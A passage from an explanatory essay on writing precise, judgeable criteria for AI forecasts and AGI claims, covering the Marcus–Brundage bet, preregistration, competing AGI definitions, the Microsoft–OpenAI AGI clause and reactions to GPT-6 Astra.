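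| Attempts | How many tries the system gets, and which of them count | "They showed us only the best one" |
| Judge | Who decides, and what they know about the entries | "Who says it's any good?" |
| Deadline | When the system must exist, and when it must succeed | "That was after the date" |
| Conclusions | What each side will say after a success and after a failure | "Impressive, but it changes nothing" |
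| Amendments | Who may change the text, and until when | "That isn't what we meant" |

A threshold is easier to defend if it sets separate standards for clear and ambiguous cases. One forecast in *AI and Its Consequences* concerns a system that enforces the touch-move rule in chess, which requires players to move a piece they have touched. The system must miss fewer than 1 per cent of blatant violations. It must also give a reasonable justification more than 90 per cent of the time in cases that people find ambiguous, where it would be unfair to demand a correct answer.

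A precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two people chose criteria based on the published revenues of three AI-related companies, such as Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Anybody can check that figure, but the bettor who doubted a crash put his risk of losing at about 4 per cent, mostly because of accidents such as fraud at one of the companies rather than a market crash.

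The number of attempts can matter as much as skill. A system that succeeds on one try in five has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). In Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, a researcher therefore forecast when AI would do parts of the job on its first try. For rebuilding the web interface of an economic model, the forecast was 10 per cent by the end of 2026 and 50 per cent by late 2027. The number of attempts matters less when a computer can pick out the good one, as with proofs, than when somebody has to read them all, as with novels.

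Deadlines cause trouble when they apply to the system as well as the result. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and their terms referred to an AI built before the contest. This condition guards against contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. Traders on a prediction market about the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over whether a newer model's success on the 2024 problems would count. One said it wouldn't, because of the date. Another said that if the model had never seen the problems, Yudkowsky or Christiano ought to declare the bet settled "at least in spirit". Appealing to the rule's purpose is reasonable, but then someone has to judge whether the result satisfies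 that purpose.

"General consensus" is a poor substitute for a judge. The creator of another market, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, planned to settle it by consensus and declined to bet on it because the rule wasn't well defined.

People who set a criterion most often forget to write down what they will conclude if it is met. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, found it "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's victory, a special-purpose success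 that didn't generalize to much else. People had named the task decades ahead, but Yudkowsky and Marcus had never agreed on what a proof would show.

### What advance commitment did for medicine and psychology

Many medical researchers preregister their studies, meaning they publish the hypothesis, measure and analysis before collecting the data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. The 25 later trials had all publicly registered their main outcome in advance, and only 2 (8 per cent) found a significant benefit on it.

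Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, their researchers could have claimed that this had been their main measure from the start. Registration may not explain the whole drop, though, because ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved, which left new drugs less room to help.

Some psychology journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of such studies, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary psychology papers.

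Preregistration commits one team, whereas in an adversarial collaboration researchers who disagree design a study or analysis together, often with a neutral colleague. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method and used it to examine one of his own findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, at around $100,000. They traced the disagreement to the 2010 questions, which were better at detecting misery than at distinguishing degrees of happiness. Both men had helped to produce this answer, so neither could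 easily dismiss it.

### Marcus's offer to Musk

A bet between a sceptic and an enthusiast can work as a small adversarial collaboration, if the enthusiast accepts it. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against that prediction. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk had not replied when the article was published.

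Marcus and Ernest Davis drew up five tasks for an AI: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The offer required an AI to manage three of them by a set date. Wadhwa and Marcus's article doesn't specify a budget, a number of attempts or a judge. They wrote that AGI "would have to clear at least three" of the tasks, which sounds like a minimum requirement, but the bet on AGI would pay out at three, which makes three enough.

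Marcus later challenged Musk's bolder guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Musk's guess as missed. That is probably right, but "smarter than any one human" doesn't specify a task, so a defender of Musk could still look for one on which a 2025 system beat everyone.

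### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent who accepted. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had left OpenAI that October and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it.
2. Do much the same for new novels, including what the text only implies.
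3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction.
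8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".
10. Convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage described four of the ten tasks as ones we might expect ordinary adults to do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They left out the kitchen task so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots.

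Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The two men set several terms that were missing from the offer to Musk. For each task, developers may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They may adapt a system to a task, much as a person would study screenplays before writing one, but ten separate systems, each built for a single task, would not count. Judges whom both men accept will decide the outcome. They will have broad discretion and can take months if necessary.

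Marcus and Brundage also agreed that success on eight tasks would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI. Marcus therefore can't consistently say in 2028 that the tasks were irrelevant, although he could still say that strong evidence isn't proof. They didn't say what a failure would show. If eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, fewer must be at least some evidence against it, but Brundage hasn't said how much he would change his mind if AI succeeded at only seven.

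#### The odds

If AI can do eight tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If p is the probability that Brundage wins, he breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), which gives p = 20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 0.91.

Each man also promised to donate his own stake even if he wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. Brundage still needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. Suppose he would have given away $20,000 anyway. With the bet, he directs $22,000 if he wins and nothing if he loses. He will mind losing less, though, if he thinks well of Marcus's charity.

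Brundage's acceptance therefore suggests that he was more than 91 per cent confident, unless he thought the publicity was worth paying for. Marcus's acceptance is very weak evidence of his own forecast, because even somebody who thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of doing eight tasks should have taken his side at these odds. Marcus and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

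Eight out of ten is also harder than it looks. The tasks are neither equally difficult nor independent, but if they were, AI would need about an 89 per cent chance on each to have a 91 per cent chance of managing at least eight. If AI did the other seven tasks, including the proofs, Brundage would still need a Pulitzer-caliber pair of books, an Oscar-caliber screenplay or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Those three tasks have the vaguest thresholds, so the judges' taste could decide the bet.

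In an early Metaculus forecast, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the combined prediction of 54 people gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning. At those odds, his expected loss was about $16,000. Forecasters on the same site were much more optimistic about some of the individual tasks with a later deadline. They gave a 99 per cent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 per cent chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs by then.

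#### The amendments

Marcus and Brundage reworded two tasks after publishing them, adding that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*. This gives the judges a standard for comparison, but it also turns a task for ordinary adults into one for professional journalists.

The change to the mathematics task was larger. A published proof often relies on dozens of earlier papers, which rely on others, and a system that had to convert all of them would have a far bigger job than the task's wording suggested. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed his concerns about the task with Davis, who had framed it. Under the amended version, the judges should use only proofs whose background is already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or can be reached by reading at most N additional pages. To succeed,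 a system must convert 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas.

This is a proper amendment, because both men accepted it before any result was known and published it with the original wording. It is also unfinished, since N is still listed as "TBA" in the terms. Requiring 20 out of 20 is severe, because a system that converts 95 per cent of suitable papers has only a 36 per cent chance of converting twenty in a row. It would need a success rate of nearly 97 per cent to have an even chance. The terms include no rule on whether it may try again with twenty new papers.

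#### What "Nobel-caliber" leaves open

Nobel committees often honour work decades later, so the judges will have to predict which discoveries deserve a prize. Mathematics has no Nobel, so the Riemann proof may not qualify, however important it is. "Paradigm-shifting" adds another condition, since many prizewinning discoveries answered a question without changing how scientists think about their field.

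Marcus's comments on the Riemann proof indicate where he and Brundage would disagree about their bet. Marcus wrote that the proof needed extensive guidance from Alpöge over several months, and that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. He didn't mention the bet, but these objections match its requirements for little or no human help and for a paradigm shift. He had accepted those requirements almost two years earlier, so he can raise the objections without moving the goalposts. Brundage could reply that nobody had said how much help counts as "little". Defining originality in research raises its own problems, but the bet could have set a limit on the number of hours of human help.

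### Where the bet stands

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he hoped to see whether Astra could make progress on them. He was describing what systems had done, but the judges have to decide what would be technically feasible within the budget. He and Brundage chose that standard so that a task wouldn't count as a failure just because nobody had a commercial reason to try it. The rule is fair, but the judges may have to guess or commission tests themselves.

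AI already looks close to passing the video-game task. In the same post, Marcus reproduced figures from the ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on small unfamiliar games. Astra scored 63 per cent, and 99 per cent with a different harness, the software that supplies a model's memory and tools and sets the format of the exchange. Marcus called this impressive but not proof of AGI. But small puzzle games are a narrower test than "almost any new video game". *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that in late November Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, predicted that by 2027 AI would beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games.

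The Riemann proof is most relevant to the task of converting proofs. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checking programs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

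That is far more formal mathematics than twenty ordinary papers should require. But Alpöge published no English proof for a system to convert, whereas the bet's task starts from other people's papers. A checking program can confirm that a Lean proof establishes a Lean theorem, but somebody still has to check that the Lean theorem means the same as the one in the paper. A system that misreads a definition could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

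Marcus doubted that the Riemann result would carry over to other fields, partly because it relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics that people had built over years. The bet's amended task assumes such libraries, so this reliance is not an objection under the bet. AI can probably convert most suitable papers already, and the judges could find out in a few weeks whether it can convert twenty out of twenty.

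### Forecasters who scored themselves

Litt also made a bet of his own. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would independently write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. He stood to win $250 or lose $750, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought an AI had less than a 25 per cent chance of succeeding. Litt was also the judge, and it is usually a bad idea for someone to judge their own bet.

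Litt conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that the result he had bet against still hadn't happened, but that he expected it very soon. Besides the date, he had been wrong to imagine that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He found that the systems' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do, and that they still lacked many human skills but made up for them with superhuman abilities elsewhere. Litt let the result he had named decide the bet, and recorded separately that it showed less than he had expected.

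Forecasters can state how confident they are by giving probabilities, which a bet at fixed odds doesn't allow. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress, published ten such forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80 per cent chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20 per cent chance. She set the deadline to the minute. If the budget mattered, the AI could spend about as much as a person would charge for the same work. If a direct test was impractical, she would rely on the judgement of friends who knew the field.

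She scored them in August with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives these verdicts:

| Area | 80% forecast | Verdict | 20% forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
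| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a 10-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

With more than four months left, the results were roughly consistent with four successes out of five in the easier column and one out of five in the harder. Ten forecasts are too few to say much about her calibration, but she concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

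The unclear verdicts come from criteria with missing parts. Cotra first thought the journal-paper forecast had obviously come true, since AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics. Then several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She called the task beaten "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, but her written forecast specified a paper. The two AI models gave different verdicts on the birthday party. Fable's was that somebody had probably done it without publishing the fact, and Sol's was that it hadn't happened yet. An agreed test with one real party and one real budget would have removed the need to guess.

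One forecast also changed without being marked as amended. In January the Slay the Spire task required a win rate "comparable to a top player". The August version refers to a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is easier to match. The change could have decided a closer case, but it did not affect this verdict, because even agents with software made for the game won none of their 21 runs at a modest difficulty setting.

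Cotra picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also makes them easier for AI. A machine can practise against a contest's marking scheme, but a wedding has no marking scheme. Insisting on exact criteria may therefore mean testing machines mainly on what they do best, which is a reason to put effort into specifying tasks that are hard to define too.

### One vague task, rewritten

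The bet's legal task reads, in full, "Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases." This leaves open which briefs, whom they must persuade, and how many a system must write without inventing a case. The following version fills in every part for one kind of brief, the opening argument in an appeal.

| Part | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI system can write opening briefs for appeals about as well as experienced American lawyers. The claim concerns results only. |
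| Force of a success | Success is sufficient for this claim. For general intelligence it is only evidence. |
| Task | A law professor with no stake in the result draws 50 new federal appeals at random, all without a brief on file yet. The system receives the trial record and the ruling under appeal. |
| Threshold | The judges prefer the system's brief in at least 20 of the 50 cases, and none of its briefs cites a case that doesn't exist. |
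| Human comparison | For each appeal, a lawyer with at least five years of such work gets 40 paid hours, the same documents and the same legal database. |
| Help and money | The system is a general-purpose model with ordinary tools. Preparation and running costs stay within $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Nobody edits or selects its text once a case begins. |
| Attempts | The system writes one brief per case. A second test needs 50 new cases, and the organizers publish both results. |
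| Judge | Each side names one retired appeals judge, and those two choose a third. They read the briefs in identical formatting, without being told the authors, and vote. They also record which brief they think a machine wrote. |
| Deadline | The system finishes its briefs by 31 December 2027, and the judges vote by 30 June 2028. |
| Conclusions | After a success, the sceptic states publicly that AI can do this work. After a failure, the enthusiast states that the tested system can't yet do it reliably. Neither result commits anyone to a view about understanding or feeling. |
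| Amendments | Both sides may change the text in writing until the professor draws the first case. The old wording stays public. Afterwards the judges may settle only what the text leaves open, and must give reasons. |

The threshold is 20 out of 50 rather than 25 because a system as good as the lawyers could miss 25 by chance. If its briefs were exactly as good as theirs, the judges would prefer them about half the time, and the system would score below 25 about 44 per cent of the time. It would reach 20 about 94 per cent of the time. A clearly worse system, whose briefs the judges prefer in only three cases out of ten, would reach 20 about 8 per cent of the time.

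The judges' guesses about authorship help check for bias. If the judges usually identify the machine and usually vote against it, the sceptic can't simply claim a victory for the lawyers, because the judges may have voted against it for being a machine.

The ban on invented cases comes from the original bet and is much stricter than it sounds. If each brief cites 30 cases, the system makes 1,500 citations. A system that invents one citation in 1,500, on average, has a 63 per cent chance of failing. The organizers should check the lawyers' citations in the same way. An enthusiast who wants a more lenient rule has to ask for it before the professor draws the first case.

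## Definitions of general intelligence used as criteria

When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced AGI in September 2026, they could have named one of the dozens of definitions that researchers and companies had published. A definition works as a criterion if two judges who want different answers would independently reach the same verdict on the same system, even if they disagree about whether the definition captures what intelligence is.

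### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the best-known definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the charter has not changed since at least March 2019.

A system that met this definition would change many people's lives whatever went on inside it, so it is worth knowing when one arrives. But the judges would first have to agree on how to measure "most". Suppose desk work takes up 45 per cent of all working hours and earns 60 per cent of all wages, and an AI outperforms people at every desk job but no manual one. That is most economically valuable work if the judges count wages, but not if they count hours. They would also have to decide whether "humans" means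 average workers or the best ones, and whether an AI that does better work at ten times the price counts as outperforming humans.

The work that counts as valuable also changes. If AI drives the price of a translation down to almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of valuable work, and the AI's success counts for less. Forecasters often avoid this problem by fixing a year, asking when AI could do more than 90 per cent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers use it for them. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that it is hard to tell whether an AI could do a job without giving it the job.

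Economic value is also an odd measure of thinking. An employer may replace a cashier with a machine simply because the machine is cheaper, and most people who can follow the plot of a film never earn money from doing so.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called *Levels of AGI*. It grades how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do, so a chess program that beats everyone is superhuman but narrow. The performance levels compare a system with people:

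| Level | How well the system performs |
|---|---|
| Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as well as half of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least as well as 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A separate scale covers how much a system does on its own, which doesn't affect its level. The researchers placed the leading language models of the time at "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

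Abram Demski and his critics disagreed about whether GPT-4 was AGI. With this scale, both sides could have accepted that it was general but not yet competent. Still, two judges could place the same system at different levels, because DeepMind's researchers described what a set of tests should be like but didn't supply one. Consider a model that programs better than 99 per cent of skilled adults but reads a floor plan worse than most of them. Its level depends on how many of the tasks resemble programming, and the judges have no agreed list.

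### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors, who include Gary Marcus, took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which test results rise and fall together in people. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

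| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Updating a short list of digits | 2 | 4 |
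| Long-term memory storage | Remembering the gist of a story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hearing whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and moving a mouse quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, because it didn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers often work around this by giving a model a search tool or a very large amount of text to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for the missing ability. A judge could reasonably object that forgetful people keep diaries and aren't considered less intelligent for it.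 Whether the workarounds count can change a model's score by up to ten points.

The judges could also differ because the list describes tasks and gives examples, but doesn't fix the questions or the marking. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may arrive at different scores. They left the questions open because a company can train a model on a published set, and the model can learn to answer those questions without mastering the task. With open tasks, evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, but they have to trust each other's choice of tests.

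The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 averaged about 63 per cent in the nine abilities other than memory storage. If memory storage carried 30 points instead of 10, and the other nine shared the remaining 70 equally, its total would fall from 57 to 44. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while being unable to retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that the total can hide weaknesses, and recommend publishing all ten scores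 with it.

A score of 100 is harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so a graduate who has forgotten calculus and can't keep a beat would fall short. If that graduate is generally intelligent, a machine with the same gaps might be too.

Psychologists have spent decades checking these tests on people, but that doesn't establish the tests' construct validity for machines, meaning how well they measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. For example, a person repeating a list of digits has to hold them in memory, while a language model still has them in its input.

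In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone may grade a newer model, but the total would mean little without a record of how the grader chose the tests and treated memory aids.

### A forecasting question with exact rules

Forecasters need a rule that says when a prediction has come true. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, wrote one for the website Metaculus. A single system has to be able to do all of the following:

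- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which both sides can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine.
- Assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, when it has a suitable robot body.
- Score at least 75 per cent in every subject, and 90 per cent on average, on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.
- Solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

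The system must also be unified enough to explain an exam answer or describe its progress on the car, so that developers can't qualify by combining four specialized programs. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same criteria.

Two judges would agree about the exam and the programming problems, and probably about the car. They would be more likely to disagree about the Turing test, because somebody has to decide whether the organizers designed it well. The rules also accept a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the conditions, which would be a weakness if the developers had money at stake.

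The bigger doubt about Barnett's rules is whether the result would matter to anyone. A system that could run a hospital but couldn't build the car would fail, while one that did all four tasks might be useless at managing a project for a month. The rules give up some of the meaning of "general AI" so that people can agree on the result. That suits a forecasting site, but not someone who wants to know what machines can do.

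In October 2025 the forecasters' estimate for this question was October 2033. By July 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030, almost three years earlier. The median for a companion question about "weakly general" AI barely moved over the same period, from 15 August to 3 September 2027. Both questions were still open in July 2026.

### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes judging definitions by whether they can settle disputes. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, gives each definition a grade of low, partial or high on five points and refuses to add the grades up. Here are four of the results, including the one for François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning:

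| Definition | Competent judges could agree on the outcome | Requires breadth | States the role of autonomy | Specifies the comparison | Keeps its meaning over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

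The questions are good, but some of the grades are doubtful. The charter gets only "partial" for autonomy, supposedly for not stating its position, although its definition begins with "highly autonomous". Hendrycks and colleagues get "high" in the first column even though they expect graders to differ. Aguilera Briones did all the grading alone and says that independent graders still need to try the method, which is particularly important because the proposal is about whether judges agree.

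Aguilera Briones applied the definitions to the claim that AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, a definition based on performance could support the claim if the judges accepted the choice of tasks. AI rated only "Emerging" on DeepMind's scale and did not meet the definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues or by Chollet. The charter's definition could not be applied without evidence about jobs. The phrase "well-educated adult" also lends the claim some authority, but Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match that adult across all ten abilities, while the claim requires only that it outperform the adult at many tasks.

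The proposal adds a separate check of who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules. An author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition, but outsiders have little protection if that author also decides when a system has met it.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

For several years, a decision that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have had financial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to Willison, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

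The charter's definition is much too loose for a contract like that. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a different test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Although this test uses a dollar figure, deciding whether systems are "able to generate" that much still requires a forecast. The test also measures profit rather than intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

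In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). This requirement was sensible because OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would use. In February 2026, the companies said only that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

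Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Both companies published the same list of terms, which mentions neither AGI nor the panel (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026).

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
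| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud for OpenAI's API until AGI | OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud |

Willison concluded from the new wording on payments that the AGI clause no longer applied, and so did Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company. They are clearly right about the payments, but the public terms leave open whether a verdict on AGI could still affect the research rights.

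Few companies had stronger reasons than these two to define "AGI" precisely, or more money for lawyers to help them do it. They tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally tied the payments to a calendar date.

### GPT-6 Astra and the older tests

Just over four months after that amendment, Brockman said of GPT-6 Astra that "for me personally", AGI had arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more careful version of the claim, that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model". The October 2025 terms would have required a panel to check any formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but under the April terms the payments would continue regardless of any declaration.

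The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) compares Astra with tests proposed since 1950. It notes that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test of AGI.

| Evidence | Tests |
|---|---|
| Results for Astra itself | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 41.4% on AutomationBench |
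| Results only for earlier GPT models | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to originate something its designers can't account for |
| Proposed tests that call for a robot | The coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |

Astra also did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, though their makers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Benchmarks scored in percentages usually have no pass mark for general intelligence, so it is hard to say which of them Astra passed or failed. Its 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is far below its 97.6 per cent in mathematics, but nobody had said beforehand that AGI required a score of, say, 50 per cent. The Marcus–Brundage tasks do have a pass mark, eight out of ten, and when Astra came out Marcus knew of none that any AI had achieved. Live Science also reports that independent researchers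 and benchmark makers complained that Astra's record scores depended on heavy tuning of the prompts.

AGI Society also gave Astra no credit for the work of other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's research can produce, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

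General intelligence is supposed to be a property of one system, so pooling the best results of several systems doesn't show that any of them has it. The mistake is easy to make because "for every task, some AI can do it" sounds like "some AI can do every task", but the first claim doesn't imply the second. The staff of a university may speak forty languages between them although nobody there speaks more than five, and calling the whole staff "the university" doesn't change that.

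A developer could answer by connecting the systems with a program that sends each question to the right one. The combination would be a fair candidate, but evaluators would have to test it as a whole, because the program might send questions to the wrong system and many real jobs need several abilities at once. Results from earlier versions of a model raise a similar problem, because developers change how a model talks from one version to the next. GPT-4.5 won the imitation game with the help of a persona, but a later version may be better at mathematics and worse at passing for a stranger who uses slang.

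### The argument that AGI is already here

The most careful case for arrival came out seven months before Astra. In early 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test with Jones.) From the account that Johnson wrote for the University of California and the quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

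1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, across many fields and with more than superficial skill.
2. Individual people have general intelligence. They aren't perfect, no one has mastered every field, and few make revolutionary discoveries, so a machine doesn't need to do these things either.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines in the same way.
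4. Language models converse as well as people, win gold medals in olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
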